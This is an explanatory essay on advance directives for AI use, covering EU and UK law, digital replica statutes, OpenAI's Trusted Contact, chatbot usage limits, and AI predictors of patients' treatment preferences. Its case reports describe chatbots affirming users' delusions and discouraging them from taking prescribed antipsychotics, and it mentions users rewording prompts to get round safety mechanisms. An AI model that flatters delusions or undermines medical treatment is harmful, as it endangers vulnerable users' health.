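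Maya doesn't have to opt out of such systems, and a company can't escape the ban by getting her to accept them in its terms of service. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Maya can complain to a regulator, but the act gives her no personal right to have the ban enforced.

The harm threshold leaves out much of the influence that an advance directive might address. A summer of warm replies about prayer may have changed Maya's beliefs, but she would struggle to show significant harm before acting on them. The hidden persuasion in the Velez experiment barely shifted opinions, so it would probably not meet the threshold either.

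The ban shouldn't stop an assistant from following Maya's instructions. The act's preamble says the ban doesn't affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent. Openly steering her towards sleep, under a plan she wrote with her clinician, is much closer to treatment than to deception.

Under a related duty, those who use high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people would have to tell those people that AI is involved. This would cover some of the advisory systems that Article 22 misses. But Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records a May 2026 deal that postponed the duty's start from August 2026 to fixed later dates. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would limit some AI chatbot interactions, but it is not yet law.

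### Does consent have to be easy to withdraw?

The GDPR also contains the biggest legal obstacle to Maya's self-binding. Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent to data processing at any time, and it must be "as easy to withdraw as to give consent". UK law has the same rule. If Maya set up her instructions with a tap, she should be able to end whatever depends on her consent just as easily in October.

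Some of the company's use of Maya's data doesn't depend on her consent. Consent is one of six legal bases the GDPR lists for using personal data, and another is performing a contract with the person. If Maya asks for a plain £500 cap on orders, the company needs only the price of each order to provide the service she signed up for, so withdrawing consent wouldn't remove the cap. She might still be able to end the contract, and consumer law could strike down a lock that was unfairly long or hard to get out of.

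Article 9 also prohibits using health data unless a further exception applies, and having a contract doesn't count as one. Data about religious belief has the same protection, which matters for the mission.

| Part of Maya's arrangement | Data it needs | Likely basis | Does it survive withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on every order over £500 | Prices | Contract | Yes, until the contract ends |
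| Cap that starts when she seems manic | Health | Explicit consent | No |
| Ban on discussing the mission | Health, perhaps religion | Explicit consent | No |
| Alert to her sister | Health | Explicit consent | No, except perhaps in an emergency |

The year-round cap is therefore on firmer legal ground than the cap that applies only during an episode, even though it restricts her much more. A company that wanted to offer a dependable lock would have a reason to offer the cruder, year-round cap.

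Other exceptions can also justify using health data. One allows it to protect someone's vital interests when they can't consent, so it might cover an alert if Maya were suicidal and had lost capacity, but almost certainly not an alert to save her money. Another covers health care by professionals bound by secrecy, which would suit monitoring by her clinic better than monitoring by a technology company. A third allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest under a proportionate law. A legislature could use it to create an AI version of the self-binding statutes that some places have for psychiatry.

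Someone defending Maya's lock could also argue that a withdrawal made during mania isn't valid, because withdrawing consent requires capacity, just as giving it does. The GDPR doesn't address this directly. The argument has some force, but accepting it would leave the company to judge whether its own customer had the capacity to tell it to stop.

A better option may be to make consent harder to give. If Maya had to spend an hour with a witness to set up the monitoring, requiring the same to cancel it would arguably be "as easy". Dutch law similarly requires the same formalities to revoke a self-binding directive as to make one. But the GDPR also lets people withdraw consent "at any time", so a two-week waiting period before cancellation would be much harder to defend than an hour with a witness.

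### Selling a likeness in advance

Legislators have also limited advance consent to digital replicas, realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. For example, a voice actor might sign a contract that lets a studio use her voice "in any medium, for any purpose, forever". Ten years later, the studio could have an AI system record audiobooks in her voice and stop hiring her.

California's AB 2602, signed in 2024, makes a contract term unenforceable for new performances if the term lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union properly represented the performer in the deal. The rest of the contract remains in force.

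The law still allows broad advance consent, for example from a film star whose lawyer negotiated the replica terms. It is based on the assumption that vague wording is most dangerous when nobody has explained what it might come to mean, which is close to Anderson's objection to irrevocable psychiatric directives. The law covers only contracts for personal or professional services, so it wouldn't protect someone who uploads their voice to an app for fun.

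A second California law from 2024, AB 1836, covers replicas of dead people. Anyone who uses one in a film or recording without the rights holder's consent can owe at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. A person can pass these rights on in a will, and they last 70 years after death, but they exist only if the person's voice or likeness had commercial value when they died. If a company sold Maya's family a chatbot that imitated her, this law would probably not help anyone who knew she would have hated it.

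New York has a similar rule on vague replica contracts, and in December 2025 it strengthened the requirement for heirs or executors to approve commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in 2025, would limit a living person's licence to ten years. California would be sensible to add such a limit, since even people who agree to a specific description can't predict what a replica will be able to do decades later.

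Intimate images have stricter rules. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* page, creating a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence on 6 February 2026.

France comes closest to an advance directive for data. The GDPR doesn't cover the personal data of people who have died, but since 2016 French law has let people leave instructions for their data after death, change those instructions at any time, and name someone to carry them out. Companies can't remove this right through their terms of service.

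### Refusing AI in medicine

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose a much broader veto in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They argue that patients should be able to refuse AI involvement even if a doctor makes the final decision.

One of their reasons is that doctors help patients work out what they value. A patient choosing between surgery and watchful waiting may not know how much she fears incontinence until someone asks. If an AI system has already ranked the options, that conversation may never happen. They also point out that AI systems can be biased and opaque, so a patient may be unable to tell whether the advice works for people like her. Finally, a patient may reasonably worry that widespread medical AI will harm society, for example by causing doctors to lose their skills, and not want to contribute to it.

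The first reason is stronger for treatment planning than for diagnosis, because what to do about a shadow on a scan often depends on the patient's values, but whether it is cancer doesn't. The third reason would justify protecting a refusal even if the AI were more accurate, much as the law lets people refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons.

Replying in 2020, Iñigo de Miguel Beriain accepted a patient's right to refuse AI involvement but based it on autonomy and pluralism, because otherwise someone would have to judge whether each patient's worries were rational. He would limit the right if honouring a refusal would cause unnecessary harm, lead to futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

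Breast screening shows how much can be lost when a patient refuses AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. They needed 61,248 readings for about 53,000 women, while a control group of almost the same size needed 109,692. On these figures, a woman who refuses AI gives up about a 1 in 700 chance of having a cancer detected at that screening, although some of the extra cancers may never have harmed anyone. Her screening also takes about 0.9 more readings than it would with AI. If 100 women refuse, the extra readings would be enough to screen about 80 others with AI.

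The first burden falls on the woman herself, and medical law generally lets adults accept risks of that kind. The second falls on other people in the queue, which is a good reason to make refusers wait longer when radiologists are scarce. But longer waits would be unfair to patients from groups on whom the AI works badly, because they have the best reason to refuse.

Existing law gives patients roughly half of what Ploug and Holm want. An English patient with capacity can refuse an AI-assisted scan, as she can any other procedure. But the Court of Appeal held in *Burke* (2005) that patients can't demand a treatment their doctors consider unsuitable, so she probably can't insist on an AI-free alternative. A blanket refusal written in advance would be even harder to follow, because AI may already be part of the scanner. Her doctors could act on a narrower refusal, such as "no AI in choosing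 my treatment, because I want to discuss the options with a person."

### Influence that comes through other people

To use any of these vetoes, a person must identify a decision or a use of data that concerns her. But much of AI's influence on her will come through other people's use of AI, which she can't control.

Daniel could refuse automated decisions by his employer, but his manager could still ask a chatbot who deserves a promotion, consider its answer and choose someone else. Article 22 would not apply because a person made the decision, and neither would California's rules if the manager's review was genuine. Even if Daniel avoids chatbots entirely, he may still read articles that journalists wrote with AI, or vote in an election where AI persuaded his neighbours.

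Governments can exempt themselves more directly. Article 22 lets them authorise automated decisions by law, while California's rules bind only businesses, which the CPPA says do not include government entities. A Californian who could opt out of a private lender's automated assessment might have no similar right when a public agency decides on her benefits.

The AI Act's manipulation ban is broader than the individual vetoes because it also covers harm to people other than the person manipulated. If a chatbot deceived Maya's sister into emptying their joint account, the ban could apply even though Maya had never used the system.

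But most influence through relatives is neither deceptive nor illegal. Even if Maya forbids her own assistant to assess her mood, her sister can paste Maya's messages into a different chatbot and ask whether they look manic. If the answer is yes, her sister may take away Maya's bank cards that evening, and Maya may never learn that an AI system was involved. The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities, although the chatbot's provider still has duties under it.

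## What can people already set in advance with chatbots?

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets adults who use ChatGPT name someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. It resembles an advance directive because people agree to the alert while they are well, for a time when they may not ask for help themselves. If Maya uses ChatGPT, she can name her sister as her contact, but she can't stop her sister from consulting another chatbot about her.

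### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests how to begin.
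5. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually, OpenAI hopes, in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message giving the general reason and asking them to check in. The message includes nothing from the conversation itself.

OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers to suicide instead of self-harm in general. It also says that reviewers will see a conversation only if ChatGPT has first warned the user. The feature works only on personal accounts, so an employee who confides in ChatGPT through a company account isn't covered.

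In the terms used for medical directives, this is advance consent to an alert, not a self-binding directive, because the user can remove the contact at any time, whatever state they are in. OpenAI therefore never has to judge whether a user has the capacity to cancel. But the alert may fail when someone is determined to be left alone, and the warning even gives them a chance to try removing the contact before the reviewers finish.

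OpenAI also says only that it "may" notify the contact, and it tells users not to rely on the feature alone. A user whose contact never received an alert would probably have a weaker legal case than Graham Calvert, whose bookmaker had agreed to a specific ban.

Maya would get only a small part of what she wants. OpenAI decides what triggers an alert, so her sister would not be told about her nights of little sleep, the mission or the £6,000 of recording equipment. Many other people are in her position. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week.

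### How many people use it, and how often is it wrong?

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). There seem to be no public figures on false alarms or missed emergencies either.

Many users may not know that the feature exists. When an NPR producer opened a new account in September 2026, ChatGPT didn't mention it during setup. When she asked about it directly, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations then, though OpenAI said it was working on this. The company also said that ChatGPT may suggest adding a contact when someone typing to it seems suicidal, which is a bad time to start a process that another person has a week to complete. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that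 ideally the feature would be offered to everyone before an emergency.

A hypothetical example shows why human review matters. Suppose a million users have named a contact, and 100 of them are in real danger in a given week. The automated check catches 90 of the 100, but it also flags one in a thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If reviewers then dismiss 95% of the false flags and confirm 90% of the true ones, contacts receive about 50 false alerts and 81 true ones. Review makes the alerts much more accurate, but it requires strangers to read the private conversations of about 1,090 people, and no alert is sent for 19 of the 100 people in danger.

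### A relapse plan for a chatbot

Morrin and colleagues propose digital advance statements, which would suit Maya better because the patient chooses the warning signs. They call the patient's standing instructions to the AI a "personalised instruction protocol".

Sapatkin says the protocol covers changes in thinking and mood as well as behaviour, so Maya's list of signs might also include racing ideas and a feeling that nothing can go wrong. According to *The Agony of Opacity*, a paper on AI and mental health support, Morrin and colleagues also suggest that software could search a user's messages for themes such as persecution or grandiosity, and look for sudden departures from their usual behaviour.

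Once the signs appear, the AI may "gently intervene". For Maya, that could mean steering the conversation away from the mission or suggesting that she ring her sister. Morrin and colleagues add "reflective check-ins" and "escalation safeguards" to the plan. "Gently intervene" could mean anything from asking about her sleep to refusing to continue, and Maya might welcome one but resent the other, so she and her clinician would need to spell out what each of the three terms allows.

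The evidence behind the proposal consists of news stories. The 2025 preprint drew on 17 cases journalists described between April and June that year, and the 2026 version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* analysed 20 media reports, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Journalists tend to report the most dramatic cases, and Morrin and colleagues couldn't establish which people were already vulnerable to psychosis. The stories are a good reason to worry about chatbots that affirm delusions, but whether written instructions would prevent this is still untested.

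*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes extending the idea to any user who wants it, since some people in the news reports had no history of psychosis. When someone starts discussing their mental health or big philosophical questions, the chatbot would ask what a crisis looks like for them, what helps, and whom they are close to. The chatbot could later use the answers to suggest talking to a particular friend, which might also make the user less emotionally dependent on it.

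The paper gives another good reason to ask in advance. In several studies, people who used chatbots for support felt shocked and rejected when a safety mechanism suddenly cut off a topic, especially if they couldn't see why. Some then learned to word their prompts to get round it. Maya might take a refusal better if she recognised it as her own rule, but this too is untested. In the middle of an episode, she might feel that her earlier self had betrayed her.

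### Safety plans after a crisis

Psychiatrists have begun to write limits on chatbots into treatment plans. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an English emergency department after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT had told him his brain was "finally unboxed", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic.

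The hospital detained him and gave him a device care plan that included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They defend the ban because he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot, and the ban was narrow, temporary and regularly reviewed. After he had improved and gone home, he agreed to keep the ban in place.

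His first ban was therefore compulsory and his second voluntary. Neither was an advance directive, but someone who has been through this could easily turn a voluntary ban into one by agreeing that it should return if the illness does. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians explore such plans with patients and include safe AI use in relapse prevention. A scheme limited to people with a psychiatric history would have missed this man, who had none.

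*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a plan for a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission". He spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. He and his clinicians agreed that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for brief, supervised tasks and rely mainly on an in-person peer group for support. Over about three months, his delusions became less intense and he grew disappointed with Noah for misleading him.

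Neither report can show that limiting the chatbot helped. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's illness, and he was also sleeping again and receiving treatment. The younger man had switched to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had a daily dose for Noah to talk him out of. That alone might explain much of his recovery.

His plan would also be hard to combine with a personalised instruction protocol, because a chatbot with no memory or chat history can't detect that Maya is writing differently from last month. She could use the two at different stages, with the AI looking for early signs while she is well and her sister or clinic cutting off access once she is ill. If she then opened a different chatbot, it might respond differently. When Shah and Morrin's patient later gave the same prompt to another language model, it suggested that he speak to a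 health professional.

### Which settings would hold at midnight?

Most people who want to limit their chatbot use have to rely on ordinary settings. These differ in whether the user can undo them immediately, and in whether conventional software or the AI model enforces them. Software can check a clock or a price, and the user can't persuade it to make an exception. A model can recognise a subject like Maya's mission, but it has to interpret her instruction each time and may let her later messages override it.

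| Setting | Who sets it | Can the user undo it at once? | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions in a chatbot | User | Yes | Model |
| Custom Rules for OpenAI's dots | User | Yes, by pausing the dot | Model, with a separate check before it acts |
| ChatGPT break reminders | OpenAI | Yes | Software |
| Claude break reminders and quiet hours | User | Yes | Software |
| ChatGPT quiet hours for teenagers | Parent | No, while the accounts are linked | Software |
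| ChatGPT's limits on sensitive content for teenagers | On by default; parent may switch them off | No | Safeguards that must recognise the content |
| Trusted Contact | User, with the contact's agreement | Yes | Software and human reviewers |

Maya can already put her list of warning signs into a chatbot's saved instructions. The model would probably follow them for a while, but nothing would stop her from deleting them in October. Custom Rules for dots have the same weakness. The separate check gives OpenAI a second chance to catch an action before a dot takes it, but that helps Maya little if she has already paused the dot or changed the rule.

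Break reminders are weaker still. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* describes a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break and closes when the user selects "Keep chatting". Anthropic's Claude lets users choose how much daily use triggers a reminder and set quiet hours for particular days. Both settings were still in beta, and according to the help page, neither "is a hard lock."

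Daniel could set Claude's quiet hours to start at eleven o'clock. If he opened the app at midnight, he would see a reminder that he had set this time aside and a button marked "Continue". A limit will stop him only if getting past it is more trouble than the session is worth to him by then, which is 1 unit, and one click is almost no trouble. The reminder might still help on nights when he has lost track of time, but not when he remembers the plan and wants to break it.

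The closest thing to the lock Maya wants is a control for parents of teenagers. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a parent can set hours when the linked account can't use ChatGPT, and that the teenager can't change settings the parent manages while the accounts remain linked. If adults could link their accounts in the same way, Maya's sister could set those hours for her. Maya would need to agree beforehand how long the link should last and how she could end it while well, because a permanent link would give her sister a parent's authority over another adult.

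Even for teenagers, some limits are firmer than others. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* warns that people can deliberately bypass its content safeguards. Linked accounts also let parents receive alerts. OpenAI already notified parents about signs of acute distress, and *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company decided in July to notify them about violations of its rules on violence as well.

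None of the adult settings in the table works like casino self-exclusion, where the business agrees to turn the customer away. Offering this can't be very hard technically, since OpenAI already turns teenagers away at their parents' request.

### Could alerts and limits do harm?

An alert about someone's state of mind requires monitoring. Trusted Contact adds less intrusion than it may seem to, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of suicide risk whether or not the user has named a contact. Naming one means that reviewers may also look at the conversation and a friend may hear about it. Maya's alert would be far more intrusive because it needs year-round monitoring. She may think this worthwhile after several episodes, but her choice wouldn't justify a company switching on the same monitoring for everyone.

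False alarms also affect the contact. In its sample message, OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may have misread the conversation and tells the recipient that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe. This may reassure them, but someone who gets such a message at two in the morning will probably still panic. Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for the contact to judge whether the alarm is real. The best remedy is for the user and the contact to discuss these alerts beforehand, which OpenAI recommends.

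Alerts might also discourage people from confiding in anyone. A user who knows that talk of suicide could reach their mother may go silent or switch to another chatbot. The feature is optional, though, and Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that focus groups of people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. But these people already belonged to peer support groups and knew that other people could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may be the least likely to nominate a contact, and the loneliest may have no one to choose.

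The choice of contact can be dangerous. A controlling partner might insist on the role and later use an alert against the user, for example in a dispute over their children. A contact who was safe when chosen may also become unsafe later. The user's freedom to cancel and the warning before each alert help protect against these risks. Making the alert irrevocable would help Maya if she removed her sister as her contact during an episode, but it could trap someone whose partner had become violent. Lockman noted that a chatbot can't help someone work out who the right person is the way a trained clinician does. Allowing only one contact per account makes a poor choice more serious, because nobody else receives the alert.

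It is also unclear whether a company will enforce limits that reduce the use of its product. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when OpenAI introduced break reminders, it said it doesn't measure success by time spent on ChatGPT. OpenAI also has legal reasons to be careful. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* traces Trusted Contact to protections for teenagers that followed a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards.

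Lawsuits of this kind give companies a strong reason to offer alerts about suicide, but a weaker reason to lock out an adult who is cheerful but stays up all night typing. OpenAI could support its statement about time spent by publishing how many people dismiss its reminders and by letting adults set a limit that they can't lift until the next morning.

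## Should an AI speak for someone who can no longer decide?

Unlike locks and alerts, which carry out a user's request, a proxy may have to decide something the user never mentioned. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, begins with such a case. A 26-year-old woman suffers severe brain damage when her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never wrote a directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have chosen.

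Most people write no directive, and many directives don't cover what eventually happens. In many countries, relatives must then use "substituted judgement", which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (others should therefore follow that decision). Software might answer the factual question better than the patient's family can. Disagreements about AI proxies are mostly about how much authority an accurate answer would have.

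### How often do relatives guess right?

The usual estimate is that proxies correctly predict patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. It comes from *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), in which David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and separately asked their proxies to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* puts the total at 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-proxy pairs. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, proxies chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly help.

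Other evidence on conversations is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%). It includes a study of 50 pairs in which proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were clearly more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew* cites research on couples in which advance care planning didn't predict how well people knew their partner's wishes.

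Earp's 2024 paper describes human accuracy as hovering around chance. A relative who answers 68% of yes-or-no questions correctly does better than a coin toss, which would get 50%, but that score may still reflect very little knowledge of the individual. If 70 in 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who guessed "refuse" every time would be right 70% of the time. The same caution applies to accuracy figures for AI.

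Relatives' own views may also influence their guesses. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which proxies' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect their recommendations.

### A model of one patient

The first proposals for using a computer to predict a patient's choices relied on population surveys. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Researchers would ask large numbers of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age, education and religion. Doctors could then look up what people like the patient tend to choose. Critics objected that a woman's refusal matters because of her own reasons, which the choices of other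 women her age can't replace.

Earp proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, in response to that objection. Developers would further train a large language model on material by or about one person. The most relevant sources would be health records, past treatment decisions and questionnaires, but emails, blog posts, social media and shopping history could contribute. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide (including how far to involve her family), and how strong and certain those preferences are. In principle, it would serve people with unusual views, whose preferences a population survey is likely to get wrong.

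This system is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

### How accurate are the systems so far?

Two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the closest thing to it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals usually hold, and a third added richer personal detail. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. None used a language model to read a person's emails. Even the demographic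 version did better than the partners, so the study also supports using population data, which makes it weaker support for Earp's argument.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments. After seeing 28 choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, but improved little with more.

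The most impressive figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, in which 15 people in Singapore trained ACPAgent, a prototype based on GPT-4o, by telling it what they valued. They then decided whether they would want CPR in five imagined situations, and saw ACPAgent's recommendation only after deciding. They agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine cites this figure on the page for its own project, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

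But in nine of those 65 cases, ACPAgent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then accepted its answer, possibly because its explanation changed their mind. It matched people's original choices in only 56 of 75 cases (75%). Going by the published choices, a rule that gave everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, so personalisation added about three correct predictions.

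Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by simulations of 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, which means the simulations were less than 85% accurate. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well gets 68% right (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the average proxy, though survey questions with several possible answers are harder to guess than yes-or-no questions.

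Some results are worse. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models barely improved at predicting a person's choices between kidney patients after seeing 20 examples. A simple statistical model trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy in one version of the test, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated people's answers about trust in health care clustered around the middle more than real people's did. This is a serious fault in a tool promoted mainly for its ability to represent unusual patients.

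Newer models may do much better than GPT-4, and they would need to, at least for decisions about life-saving treatment. In the invented ventilator figures used earlier, a wrongful death was twenty times as bad as unwanted treatment. At that ratio, a prediction of refusal must be about 95% certain before anyone acts on it alone. Brenda Grant, who feared indignity more than death, would probably have accepted a lower threshold.

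### Predicting, advising and deciding

An AI predictor might estimate a 70% chance that the woman in Earp's case would refuse tube feeding. An AI adviser would also recommend a choice and explain why, and her husband could reject its advice. An AI decision-maker would decide what the hospital does. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to inform human proxies, who would remain responsible.

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers letting patients authorise a chatbot, or "roboagent", to make their medical decisions once they lose capacity. The roboagent could be a personal AI companion or a chatbot with no training on the patient's values. A patient could therefore authorise a chatbot that has little information about her, whereas a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) built after an accident might have a lot of information about her but lack her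 permission.

The essay calls for clarity about the legal status of roboagents. In England, the Mental Capacity Act requires an attorney for health decisions to be an individual aged 18 or over, which appears to exclude a chatbot. In Singapore, even a human proxy's instructions about resuscitation don't bind doctors. A person could still ask a human proxy to consult an AI system, which is a much smaller legal step than appointing one.

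The case for going further is strongest for people with nobody to appoint. Six of the 15 people in the ACPAgent study could not name a trusted proxy. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, said in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that for a growing number of people the choice is "AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". A weak prediction may well be better than nothing for such a patient, but that doesn't mean a chatbot should overrule a relative who can speak for the patient.

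Clinicians can also come to treat an AI's advice as a decision. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that courts have preferred substituted judgement, when available, to decisions based on the patient's best interests. A clinical team might therefore feel bound by the AI's prediction even if the family thinks it is wrong.

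### A prediction is not a choice

If software could predict with 99% certainty that a healthy woman would agree to an operation, her surgeon would still have to ask her. Her consent permits the operation, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she would say. In *It Is Not About Autonomy* (2024), Marco Annoni raises the related objection that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than satisfying their preferences.

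Earp replies that critics hold the P4 to a higher standard than relatives. If a son correctly reports what his father wanted, nobody complains that the son doesn't fully understand why. This is a good answer to the demand that a machine "appreciate" the patient's reasons. But the son has authority because his father or the law appointed him, not because he is accurate, and he can be questioned about his decision afterwards. If accuracy gave authority, a hospital could replace a wife whenever the software predicted her husband's wishes better than she did.

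Earp and colleagues accept that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient who would refuse an injected medicine only because of a morbid fear of needles. This aim is humane, but somebody must then judge which of her choices express her values. This aim also makes the accuracy figures less useful, because every test so far has measured agreement with people's stated choices.

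In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) raises a more practical objection. If the patient's messages contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family should read it with the date and context that training removes. Without such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people and presents the result as her wishes. Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever", which would find relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

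The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a hundred weak clues might together support a conclusion that no single message does. A retriever can also mislead by choosing the wrong messages. Even so, a relative can check a quotation much more easily than a prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine something similar: a P4 that justifies its answer by citing an email in which a man said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

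### Whose data, and which self?

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of hospitals. A model that learned this pattern could wrongly infer that an individual Black or Hispanic patient would want every possible treatment.

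*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but many wanted to control how it was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. Patients may care less than proxies do about family control. Earp's 2024 paper cites a survey in which only 21.8% still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

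A predictor may also reflect who the person used to be instead of who she is now. About three in ten end-of-life preferences change over time, though *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that this limits human predictions too. Earp and colleagues reply that a model could include data from the past few weeks, while a directive may be many years old. But recent data doesn't help if the person was already confused when she wrote it, and more data can't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser about whether the earlier or the present self should prevail.

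A model trained on everything Maya writes in a year could mostly learn to imitate how she writes when she is ill. If she is manic for one month in twelve and writes twenty times as much during that month as in any other, nearly two-thirds of her year's text comes from the episode.

### AI inside a psychiatric directive

Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues (2021), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that patients should choose what kind of AI help they want, if any. Maya would decide which data the system may read, which symptoms it may track and report, and when it may take part. The system could suggest a first draft of her directive, update it as her circumstances change, or help clinicians when her instructions don't fit the crisis. Mouchabac and colleagues want AI to assist the patient, the care team and the trusted person, and reject letting it replace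 any of them.

They also suggest that AI might decide whether a directive applies and modify it if necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that AI must only support decisions. If software rewrote Maya's instructions in October without her approval, the new version would be a prediction of her wishes presented as a directive.

Their paper also warns that the AI's inferred preference may influence clinicians' judgement of whether a patient can express her own. If Maya refuses a drug that the system predicts she would accept, her refusal may look like a symptom. Staff then follow the prediction, and if it is wrong, it can permanently replace what she really wants.

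### What to write beforehand

Anyone who wants an AI system to have a role should describe it, because "use AI to work out my wishes" could cover anything from searching old emails to ending treatment. A cautious description for someone who has appointed her brother might read as follows.

| Point to settle | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Role | An AI system may advise my brother but may not decide for me. |
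| Sources | It may use my medical records and the attached answers, but not my emails or social media. |
| Periods to leave out | It must ignore anything I wrote during the episodes listed below. |
| Life-saving treatment | Nobody may withhold it because of a prediction alone. |
| Disagreement | If my brother and the system disagree, he decides. |
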